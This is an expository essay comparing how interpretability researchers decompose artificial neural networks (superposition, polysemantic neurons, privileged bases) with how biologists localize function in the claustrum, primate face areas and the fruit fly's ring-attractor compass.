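# Superposition versus anatomical localization as a starting point for reverse engineering

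## What counts as a starting point, and the terms needed

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished system works by breaking it into parts, describing them and checking the descriptions. Neuroscientists do this to brains, and geneticists do it to genomes. Researchers in a younger field, mechanistic interpretability, do it to artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. People who compare these fields often conclude that the biologists had a better starting point, because a brain or a genome has parts that anyone can name before the analysis begins and a trained network does not.

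An anatomist can point to the claustrum, for example, without knowing what it is for. It is a thin sheet of nerve cells on each side of the brain, between two larger structures, the insula and the putamen. Calarco, Progri and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI*, traced it by hand through digitized slices of a human brain. They measured a total volume of 2,536 cubic millimetres, about 0.13% of the brain, and an average thickness of 0.56 millimetres. The centre of each sheet was about 32 millimetres from the midline. They report that experiments have implicated the claustrum in every kind of function except basic sensory and motor processing, and that its role in humans "remains elusive".

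Anthropic described the internal state of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. Each number is the activity of one artificial neuron, and anyone with access to the model can read it. But Anthropic found that each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts, so the list does not divide into topics the way a brain divides into regions.

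A starting point is a unit that an investigator can pick out and name before knowing what it does. In biology, the next step is often anatomical localization, which means tying a function to a physical place or part, such as a brain region or a type of cell.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the case for biology's advantage runs as follows.

1. Reverse engineering needs units. An investigator has to divide a system before describing what its parts do.
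2. Biology supplies the units. Brains have regions and cell types, and genomes have loci, positions that are the same in every member of a species.
3. Artificial networks lack them. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons (superposition), and parts of it have no built-in axes (they lack a privileged basis).
4. Artificial networks are therefore the harder target.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest defence of the need for units in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He argued that nobody could learn a network's behaviour by trying out inputs, because the volume of the input space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A programmer reverse engineering a compiled program has the same problem and avoids it by reading the code, which is a finite description. But the programmer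 can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. In a network, the learned weights correspond to the instructions and the activity of the neurons corresponds to the memory, so nobody can understand a weight without knowing what it connects. Olah concluded that researchers have to break the activity into pieces that they can understand separately, except in a few simple architectures.

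*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts decomposition first, before describing the parts and validating the descriptions. It also describes an approach that skips decomposition, concept-based interpretability, in which researchers name a concept in advance and then look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. This weakens the first premise somewhat, but the method finds only what somebody thought to look for. The paper cites a small network that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect and so would not have listed in advance as a concept to check.

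Biology's units are useful at the outset mostly because they narrow the guesswork. In an online discussion, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, one participant argued that the brain's fairly consistent regional specialization gives investigators a rough idea of what a region's neurons are likely to be doing, which they can then refine. In interpretability, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hope in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that "features" will serve them as cells served biology, but they warn against taking the analogy literally because features, unlike cells, are not yet clearly defined.

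The third premise has a gap, because researchers can also name an artificial neuron before they know what it does. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers used as a model organism, is called 4c:447, after its layer and number, and that label was available before anyone discovered that the neuron detects cars. The premise has to mean that a network's nameable parts do not correspond to its functions. Requiring parts to correspond to functions is stricter than requiring them to be nameable, and the comparison is fair only if regions, cell types and loci are held to the same standard, which the claustrum, for example, has not yet met.

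### Neurons, directions and axes

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, whose output is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each input, a layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and each neuron's own axis is one such direction. A basis is a set of axes sufficient to give every point its coordinates, and the same space has infinitely many bases.

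A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, such as "is a face". That leaves open which properties count. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They also assumed that features correspond to directions, so that a feature present at strength x adds x times its direction to the layer's activity.

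Two neurons, A and B, and two features, "curve" and "fur", are enough to illustrate the remaining terms. In each drawing, the horizontal axis shows the activity of neuron A and the vertical axis shows the activity of neuron B. In the first drawing, the arrow for curve lies along A's axis and the arrow for fur lies along B's. An input with a curve and no fur lands at (1, 0), and an input with fur and no curve lands at (0, 1), so each neuron tracks one feature.

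If both arrows turn 45 degrees while the axes stay fixed, curve points up and to the right, and fur points up and to the left. A curve alone lands at about (0.71, 0.71), fur alone at (−0.71, 0.71), and the two together at (0, 1.41). Neuron B rises for either feature, while neuron A rises for curve and falls for fur, so each neuron looks mixed when studied alone. But the arrows are still at right angles, and both features can be recovered exactly: (A + B)/√2 gives curve, and (B − A)/√2 gives fur. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same pair of drawings to explain why they define superposition by the directions of features and not by the responses of neurons.

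Whether the turn matters depends on the next operation. Suppose it is a ReLU applied to each neuron. Fur alone now comes out at (0, 0.71), because the ReLU changes the negative value to zero. Half-strength curve together with half-strength fur also comes out at (0, 0.71), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart. Without the turn, neither neuron ever goes negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. This creates pressure during training to keep features on the axes. Researchers call a set of axes that the system's own structure singles out a privileged basis. Olah compared it to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte.

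The feed-forward layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, have a privileged basis, and their hidden units are called MLP neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, the word embedding and the residual stream have no privileged basis. The word embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and the residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An engineer could rotate either space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the model's output. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis, and they stress that such a basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

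A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so its features interfere with one another. For example, if features are drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, three arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another. At least two of them overlap, and a reading of one picks up a trace of the other, which is called interference. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two features that seldom occur together seldom disturb each other. Shi and colleagues also require that some procedure be able to read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

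### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and missing axes

A polysemantic neuron is an artificial neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In its summary of the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic gave the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is thus something that researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they observe it. People often use the two words as if they meant the same, and sometimes fold in the lack of a privileged basis as well. All three can come apart:

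| Example | Privileged basis | More features than dimensions | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer with one feature on each neuron | yes | no | no |
| ReLU layer with fewer features than neurons, each feature spread over several | yes | no | yes |
| ReLU layer with more features than neurons | yes | yes | yes |
| Word embedding with few features | no | no | no neurons to examine |
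| Word embedding with many features | no | yes | no neurons to examine |

People tend to forget the case in the second row, but it does occur. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small trained network in which each feature had a code made up of several neurons. The codes overlapped, and the neurons were polysemantic. The network had fewer features than neurons, so crowding cannot have forced that result.

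The dependence is stronger in the other direction. If a layer with a privileged basis holds more features than neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but others can still have a single meaning, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates. The same review also labels the axes of spaces without a privileged basis "polysemantic neurons", though it says that calling those axes neurons is meaningless. Such loose usage is one reason people confuse the three ideas.

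If features are merely turned away from the axes, as in the 45-degree drawing, a researcher can look for the rotation that realigns them. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can align them all, and the usual remedy is to train a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions that can outnumber the neurons and replace them as units of description. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and other causes each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Even observing polysemanticity is less reliable than it sounds, because a neuron's top examples can suggest a single meaning where there is none. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which examined the inputs that most strongly activate a direction and found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

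### Mixed neurons in the cortex

One objection to the argument is that neurons in the cortex are mixed too. A biological neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several task variables at once. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The mixing is linear if the effects of the variables add and nonlinear if they do not, and the review describes the linear kind as only marginally present in recordings. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* lists other reports of mixed selectivity, in the hippocampus and in the part of the cortex that processes whisker input. A neuroscientist with data only on single cells might therefore be no better off than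 the researcher with the long list of numbers, so any advantage biology has would have to come from larger units.

Shi and colleagues have good reasons to distinguish mixed selectivity from superposition, although *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives "mixed selectivity" as neuroscience's usual name for polysemanticity. In the neural coding studies they discuss, every task variable has a value on every trial, whereas in the toy models of superposition, most features are absent most of the time. The supposed benefits also differ. Nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that population activity spans, so that a simple linear readout can separate more combinations of variables, whereas superposition increases the number of features that fit into a fixed number of neurons.

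A mixed neuron in the cortex is weak evidence that the cortex uses superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) takes mixed selectivity as grounds for assuming superposition in both brains and artificial networks. But it concedes that the tuning of visual neurons, from cells early in the visual pathway to face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and even species, which suggests that some prominent features do have dedicated neurons.

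### What the network researcher has instead

A year before the essay on variables, Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) described why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network without noise while it processes millions of inputs, and the neurons will be unchanged when they return. They can read every connection and its strength, whereas neuroscientists with a complete wiring diagram still lack the strengths. They can silence any neuron, fix it at a chosen value or rewrite individual weights. Some architectures also repeat the same neuron at every position in an image, which leaves fewer neurons to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000 distinct ones. Finally, everyone can work on an exact copy of the same network,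 so other groups can check any neuron that one group identifies, whereas neuroscientists soon lose access to the cells they report.

This access doesn't show a researcher where to divide the network. Anthropic's researchers could record and manipulate everything in their small language model and still found that individual neurons had no consistent relationship to its behaviour. The access does make a proposed unit quick and easy to test. Inferring that a network is a harder target because it lacks units therefore requires the further assumption that this lack adds more difficulty than the access removes.

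That trade-off affects how long interpretability will take, and some researchers think there is little time. According to an attendee's account of the 2026 Cosyne neuroscience conference, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah told the audience that they had "two to three years" to make a difference to the impact of AI. Sparse dictionaries are slow relative to that schedule. Anthropic judged that finding the full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its methods of the time would take vastly more computation than training the model had. In the autumn of 2026, two groups made a case that single neurons are readable, which would make much of that work unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron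 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Interpretability researchers therefore disagree about the third premise.

### Four questions for every case

Brains, genomes and networks differ so much that a comparison needs the same questions for each:

1. What unit was available before anyone knew its function?
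2. What tied a function to it?
3. What did researchers find inside it?
4. Can they match it from one individual to the next?

The available unit in the claustrum is a sheet with visible borders, although some of them blur near the amygdala even under the microscope. No evidence has tied it to a function. The medical literature contains only nine cases of people born without a claustrum on either side, all with widespread damage elsewhere in the brain, and electrical stimulation during surgery has had inconsistent effects. Calarco and colleagues saw no clear structural basis for subdividing it. Its anatomy was broadly the same in ten other donor brains, with some variation in the lower part, where the sheet breaks up into small islands.

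Neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is nearly the opposite case. Researchers know that it detects cars, and they know every weight that leads into it. But the number 447 identifies the neuron only in copies of that trained network. If engineers train a new network from a different random start, the numbering is arbitrary, and a researcher has to search for the car detector by what it responds to.

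## Brain regions: the face-selective areas of temporal cortex

The oldest way to localize a brain function is to observe what people can no longer do after part of the brain is damaged. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man who seemed to understand speech but could say little except the syllable "tan". The man died within days, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. He concluded that producing speech depends on that part of the brain. This method requires a patient with brain damage, but no theory of how the tissue works. Strokes and tumours rarely follow anatomical borders, so they usually damage more than the region of interest.

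Brain scanners let researchers look for such places in healthy people. Their best-documented find is an area that responds to faces.

### A face area in the fusiform gyrus

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are more active. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned people as they looked at faces or assorted common objects, and searched for areas that responded more to the faces. They found one in 12 of 15 subjects, in the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain.

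Faces differ from objects in many ways, so this contrast alone could not establish what the area was responding to. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore located the area in each person separately and ran further tests on it, each with five subjects. The area responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions of them, and more to photographs of faces than of houses. It also responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which are also human and animate. It still responded more to faces than to hands when subjects had to match successive pictures, a task that demands attention and fine comparison for both. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the area is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

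### Recording inside a patch

A voxel, the smallest unit of an fMRI image, contains hundreds of thousands of cells. A face area could therefore consist of face cells, or of a mixture in which face cells are somewhat more common. For a long time, recordings from macaque monkeys supported the second possibility. Physiologists had found scattered clusters of face-selective cells in the temporal lobe, but these cells made up no more than 20 to 30% of the cells in any region.

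Earlier researchers may have been putting their electrodes in the wrong places. In 2006 researchers at Harvard Medical School and the University of Bremen used fMRI to decide where to record. They showed two macaques 96 images, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns, and located several patches that preferred faces. They then lowered electrodes into the most prominent patch, about 16 square millimetres of cortex in a groove called the superior temporal sulcus, and recorded every cell they found, 405 in all. About four in five responded to at least one image. Of these, 97% met the usual criterion for face selectivity, a response to faces at least twice as strong as to other objects. That figure includes cells that faces inhibited; without them it is 90%. The few other objects that activated the population were round, including a clock and an apple.

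Later counts have mostly been lower. Recordings in the same patch over the next six years gave figures from 82 to 94%, and a group that believed it had sampled the patch's margins found about 42%. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent recordings, in which 54.5% of visually responsive cells in one middle patch and 51.6% in a patch further forward passed a threshold for face selectivity. That threshold used a different measure, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the 97%. The claim that a patch consists entirely of face cells depends on where the electrode goes and where the experimenter sets the threshold.

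### The axis code

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) tested two accounts of how face-selective cells could represent individual faces. In an exemplar code, each cell fires most for one particular face and less as faces differ more from it. In an axis code, each cell's firing rate reflects where a face falls along one direction of variation among faces.

Chang and Tsao first turned faces into coordinates. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 photographs and used their positions to describe each face's shape. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks sat in the average position, which removed the shape and left what they called appearance. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Each face became a point in a 50-dimensional face space,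 and they could turn any point in it back into a realistic face. They generated 2,000 such faces and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 face-selective cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in an anterior patch called AM.

*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the axis code as r = **c**·**f** + c₀, where r is the cell's response, **f** is the list of the face's coordinates, **c** is the cell's list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis. Suppose faces had only two coordinates and a cell's weights were 2 and 1. Faces at (1, 0) and (0, 2) would look different, but **c**·**f** would be 2 for both, so the cell would fire equally for them. An exemplar cell tuned to the first face would fire less for the second.

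Chang and Tsao found that real cells fit the axis model. A cell's firing rose steadily as faces changed along its axis and stayed nearly flat as they changed at right angles to it. In a stricter test, they worked out a cell's axis during the recording session, then showed the monkey new faces built to differ only at right angles to that axis. The cell responded almost identically to all of them. The model also explains why some cells in AM had seemed to pick out a few particular people but also responded to other faces with no obvious resemblance to them. According to the model, these faces differ only in ways that don't affect the cell's firing.

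For 32 cells, the axis model explained an average of 57% of the variance in responses to faces not used in the fitting, compared with 42% for the exemplar model. Because neurons are noisy, even the cells' own earlier responses could predict only about 71% of the variance, so the axis model explained about four fifths of what was predictable.

A linear code also makes it possible to estimate a face from the cells' firing. Chang and Tsao fitted the relation between firing and coordinates on 1,999 of 2,000 faces, then used it to estimate the remaining face's coordinates from the cells' activity. The reconstructed faces strongly resembled the originals. Using the estimates to pick out which of 40 faces the monkey had seen gave the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. They recorded the cells one after another and pooled the data afterwards, whereas a brain would have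 to read all the cells at once.

Each cell in this scheme was significantly tuned to 6.1 of the 50 dimensions on average. No single cell represents a person, and identity could be recovered only from many cells together. This is not evidence of superposition, because the space had far fewer dimensions than the sample had cells. The figure of 6.1 also depends on the coordinates the experimenters chose, and rotating the 50 axes would change it without changing any of the model's predictions. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the neurons' own axes are special. Using a different space does change the predictions. With coordinates computed directly from the pixels, the same kind of model explained only about 30% of the variance.

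After newspapers reported that the face code had been cracked, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected in a commentary. They wrote that physiologists had long known that face cells vary in their response to individual faces, and had already proposed that populations of cells encode identity, so the rival idea of one neuron per face was a straw man. Their complaint about novelty is fair. But the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao rejected is less extreme than one neuron per face, and the cells' flat responses to changes at right angles to the axis are evidence against that model, regardless of who first proposed a population code.

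### Two codes in the same cells

The 2026 recordings showed that a cell's weights change, contrary to the axis code's assumption that they stay the same. Shi, Bi and colleagues showed macaques at least a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each image by 60 coordinates taken from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify objects. They computed two axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. The two axes were uncorrelated across the population, whereas they would have agreed if each face cell applied one rule to all images.

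The mismatch arose because the face axis changed during the response. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis lined up with its object axis, and both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. The face axis then changed within about 20 milliseconds. In the two main dimensions of the space, it reversed direction in 62% of cells in the middle patch, and cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. Cells showed no such change after an object appeared. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and one trained on the late responses also failed on the early ones.

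The authors interpret the early code as detecting that a face is present and the late code as working out whose it is. Because the anterior patch switched later than the middle one, they doubt that feedback from it caused the middle patch to switch, and suggest connections within the patch instead. For reverse engineering, the result means that a cell encodes different things early and late in its response. Averaging over the whole response, as earlier studies did, mixes the two codes.

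### Haxby's objection

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) argued that information about faces is not confined to the regions that prefer them, and that those regions also carry information about other things. They scanned six people viewing faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They analyzed the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across the underside of the temporal lobe, rather than just finding the voxels that responded most. They split each person's data in half and checked whether, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for shoes.

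Haxby and colleagues could identify which of two categories a person was viewing from voxel responses in temporal cortex in 96% of comparisons. When they excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either category, accuracy fell only to 94%. Using only the small region that responded most to faces, they could still identify what a person was viewing in 83% of comparisons, with results above chance for every category except shoes. They concluded that the fusiform face area is not dedicated to faces but is part of a more extended representation of all objects.

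Kanwisher replied with a pattern analysis, published with Mona Spiridon in 2002. They reported that the face area carried little information for distinguishing between kinds of non-face objects, and took this as support for specialization. Cowell and Cottrell later trained a single artificial network on six of the photograph categories from an earlier fMRI study and analysed its object layer as if its units were voxels. The network produced results consistent with both studies, even though the studies contradict each other. Pattern analysis alone therefore seems unable to settle the dispute.

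The macaque recordings suggest how both sides could be partly right. The object axes of face cells point towards faces, so a face cell's response to an object roughly measures how face-like the object is. A clock, for example, evokes a stronger response than most objects. If human face cells work similarly, a bottle and a chair would produce different patterns in the face area because they resemble a face to different degrees. An experimenter could tell the two apart from these patterns even if the rest of the brain never used them to recognize bottles or chairs.

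### Stimulation and damage

Researchers have to interfere with the brain to learn what it does use. According to Shi, Bi and colleagues, passing current through a macaque face patch strikingly distorts the animal's perception of faces but not of other objects. In human patients, stimulating face-responsive sites on the fusiform gyrus has most often caused a brief failure to identify faces. These results favour Kanwisher's view, because if the face area contributed to seeing all objects, current should distort perception of them as well. However, current spreads through tissue and along connections, so stimulation shows that a place matters to face perception but not how far the responsible tissue extends.

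Evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognize individual faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. Haxby and colleagues admitted that their distributed account did not explain how a lesion could have such a selective effect, since they had found no part of the region that carried information about only one category. But they also said it was unclear whether damage limited to an area that prefers one category could cause any such selective deficit. Broca faced the same problem, because a lesion can settle the question only if it is small and in exactly the right place.

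### Borders and origins

Some people with epilepsy have electrodes implanted deep in the brain for medical reasons, and researchers can use these to see where face responses begin and end more directly than with fMRI. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, a 2023 review, maps face-selective sites in 84 such people. The sites are scattered widely along the underside of the brain, but the response is by far the largest in the outer part of the right fusiform gyrus. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025), sites that responded to face-like objects, such as a house whose windows resemble eyes, were also widespread but clustered in a narrow strip running from the back of the brain into the front of the temporal lobe. The vast majority of these sites also responded to real faces.

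*Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (2026) also traces face-selective activity from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, to the anterior temporal lobe. Because the activity in these regions overlaps in time, the paper argues that face recognition does not proceed up a hierarchy of stages. This fits poorly with the usual account of the macaque patches, in which AM is the final output stage, although the two are hard to compare directly because the species and methods differ. The human data are evidence for a region with a clear peak but not for a sharp edge.

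Macaque cortex also looks graded. Each piece of inferotemporal cortex prefers some part of the plane formed by the two main dimensions of AlexNet's object space, and these preferences form a map across the cortical surface. The face patches occupy one quadrant of this map, alongside areas that prefer other categories. Shi, Bi and colleagues found isolated face-selective cells outside the patches. Many neurons outside the patches changed axes for their own preferred images, but more weakly and less consistently than cells inside.

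Researchers still disagree about why temporal cortex has face-selective areas. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023) describes two long-standing views. The first is that the area is specific to faces and probably inherited. The second is that it serves expertise, and responds most to faces because nearly everyone has looked at them daily since birth. To test this, supporters of the expertise view trained people to tell apart invented figures called Greebles and looked for a stronger response in the face area. But Greebles look somewhat like faces, so an increase could come from the training or from the resemblance. The discovery of a rapid switch doesn't settle the question, because it describes how cells behave in adult monkeys, and either inheritance or experience could have produced those cells.

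### Answers to the four questions

The fusiform gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus could be identified as units before anyone knew their function. The face area became a unit only when Kanwisher and colleagues looked for tissue that responded more strongly to faces and drew its border from those responses. This is close to the concept-based approach in interpretability. Biologists had an advantage in this case because they could search in roughly the same place in each brain, while the numbering of neurons in artificial networks doesn't provide a consistent place to search.

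A scanning contrast with controls, recordings from single cells, and the effects of stimulation all tied the area to faces. Stimulation is the most important evidence because only it shows that the brain depends on the area to see faces. Within the area, researchers found a population code rather than smaller compartments for individual people. They could read the code only after building a mathematical space of faces, and the code changes partway through the response. Researchers used localization to decide where to put the electrodes, but they still had to find the directions in the cells' activity, much as interpretability researchers do in neural networks.

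The region can be matched across individuals, though not precisely. *The Hierarchical Brain Network for Face Recognition* reports a face region in the right fusiform gyrus of 95% of subjects and in the left of 98%. Across the group, the right region could fall anywhere in a zone of 5,851 cubic millimetres, but each person's region averaged 923, so an investigator who knew only the zone would usually miss the region in a given person. The same study lists more than twenty regions that respond more to faces than to objects, some in the frontal lobe. The hemisphere also varies. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, about half the subjects in the 1997 study showed the area only on the right.

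The 2006 group found the middle patch in all seven macaques they had scanned by then. In the two they recorded from, the patch was on the lip of the groove in one and at the bottom in the other, so the researchers insisted on scanning each animal before inserting an electrode. Chang and Tsao could compare individual cells from two monkeys by placing the cells' axes in the same face space, but they could not tell which cell in one monkey was the counterpart of a given cell in the other.

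## Cell types: the fly's internal compass

Many of a fruit fly's neurons have the same shape, position and connections in every fly, so researchers can often match individual neurons between animals, unlike Chang and Tsao with their face cells. A cell type is a class of neurons that share these properties and use the same genes. Biologists have explained how a few cell types in the fly brain keep track of which way the fly is facing.

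These cells are in the central complex, a region of about 3,000 neurons in the middle of the brain. Two of its parts are important here, the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body and the handlebar-shaped protocerebral bridge. Anatomists had mapped insect brains long before anyone could observe these cells' activity. Heinze (2021), in *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*, recalls a 1976 atlas that showed neurons' projections throughout the housefly brain in unprecedented detail.

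### A bump that follows the fly's heading

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) recorded from central complex cells now called EPG neurons. Each cell receives input in a single wedge of the ring-shaped ellipsoid body, and together the cells cover the whole ring. The flies carried a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Each fly walked on a ball floating on air while its head was held still under a microscope. A screen around the fly showed a vertical stripe that moved as the fly turned.

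A single bump of activity, about 82 degrees wide, travelled round the ring with the stripe. To estimate the fly's heading, the researchers drew an arrow from the centre of the ring through each of 16 wedges, made its length proportional to the activity there, and added the arrows. The direction of the sum followed the stripe, with an offset that differed between flies.

The bump seems to track the fly's heading rather than copy what the fly sees. A copy would have been wider and more complicated when the scene had many features, but such a scene still produced one bump of about the same width. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced only one. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, although errors accumulated. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump usually stayed in place, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

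### The ring attractor, step by step

Theorists had proposed a network with these properties decades earlier to explain cells in mammals that fire when the animal faces a particular way. They called it a ring attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. The design has three parts:

1. Neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another, directly or through other cells. Once a bump forms, this local excitation keeps it going without outside input.
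2. Active neurons also cause broad inhibition around the ring. This stops the bump from spreading and suppresses any rival bump.
3. A second set of neurons receives a copy of the bump and sends it back one step further round the ring. These neurons become more active when the animal turns, and so push the bump along.

The first two parts allow the bump to rest anywhere on the ring, so its position can store any heading. But nothing inside the ring can correct the bump if it drifts, so the fly's compass needs landmarks.

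Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified a cell type, the PEN neuron, with the wiring for the third part. EPG neurons carry the bump from the ellipsoid body to both halves of the bridge, and PEN neurons carry it back. The PEN neurons divide the ring of the ellipsoid body into eight tiles. Those from the left half of the bridge connect one tile clockwise of where the signal started, and those from the right half connect one tile anticlockwise.

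Suppose the tiles are numbered clockwise and the bump is on tile 3. The left PEN neurons excite tile 4 and the right ones excite tile 2. If the fly walks straight ahead, tiles 2 and 4 receive equal excitation and the bump stays still. If the fly turns left, the left PEN neurons become more active, tile 4 receives more excitation than tile 2, and the bump moves clockwise. The EPG neurons on tile 4 then drive PEN neurons that excite tile 5, and the movement continues until the turn ends. The bump moves in the opposite direction to the fly, just as a compass needle turns relative to its case.

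Turner-Evans and colleagues built a mathematical model with 54 EPG and 18 PEN neurons. In the model, the loop through the PEN neurons sustained a bump of activity without direct excitation between EPG neurons. But the model needed strong, uniform inhibition from EPG to PEN neurons, and the researchers did not know which cells provided it. The modelled bump also got stuck during slow turns, which they did not see in real flies.

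### Recording, stimulating and blocking one type

Geneticists have bred fly lines in which an added gene is active mainly in a chosen cell type. Depending on the gene, an experimenter can make those cells glow when active, fire in response to light, or stop passing on signals when the fly is warm. Some lines also affect other cells.

Turner-Evans and colleagues used all three methods. Recordings from 12 individual PEN neurons showed that they fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. The spikes came about 120 milliseconds after the turn reached its top speed, so these cells were responding to turns rather than causing them. In the ellipsoid body, the PEN bump led the EPG bump by about 21 degrees during the fastest turns. When the researchers swapped the two coloured indicators between the cell types,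 the lead fell to about 7 degrees and its increase with speed was no longer statistically significant.

In dissected brains, activating PEN neurons with light reliably excited EPG neurons. Strong light on the EPG neurons also excited the PEN neurons, but weaker light sometimes excited them, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect. The researchers suspected that other cells were involved.

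Finally, they blocked the PEN neurons' output by warming the flies to 31°C. Warm flies walk more, and in control flies this strengthened the bump. In flies with blocked PEN neurons, the bump stayed weak and varied more. Their model had predicted that the bump would also move less, but it often drifted. This is good evidence that PEN neurons help sustain the bump, but it doesn't show how much they are responsible for moving it.

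*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, 2017) tested the attractor more directly, using light to replace the bump in a flying fly with an artificial one. The circuit then maintained the artificial bump, as a ring attractor should. Other evidence suggests that the fly uses the compass. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that disrupting the part of the circuit that stabilizes the bump impaired freely moving flies on a test of spatial memory, and that disrupting the part that updates the bump impaired them in a different way.

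### What the wiring diagram changed

The 2017 model relied on light microscopy, which shows where the branches of two neurons overlap but not whether they connect. A connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of tissue, requires an electron microscope. According to *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*, electron microscopy confirmed the core components of the ring attractor and revealed features nobody had predicted.

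Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, analysed the whole region using a map of about 25,000 neurons from one female fly. They identified a key connection from the EPG neurons to cells that run along the bridge, now called Δ7 neurons. The wiring suggests that these cells shape the bump into a smooth wave before passing it on. The earlier team had suggested Δ7 neurons as a possible source of the missing inhibition, but Chang, Huang and Lo (2023), in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, still described its source as controversial. Some researchers favoured the ring neurons, which supply the ellipsoid body with visual information.

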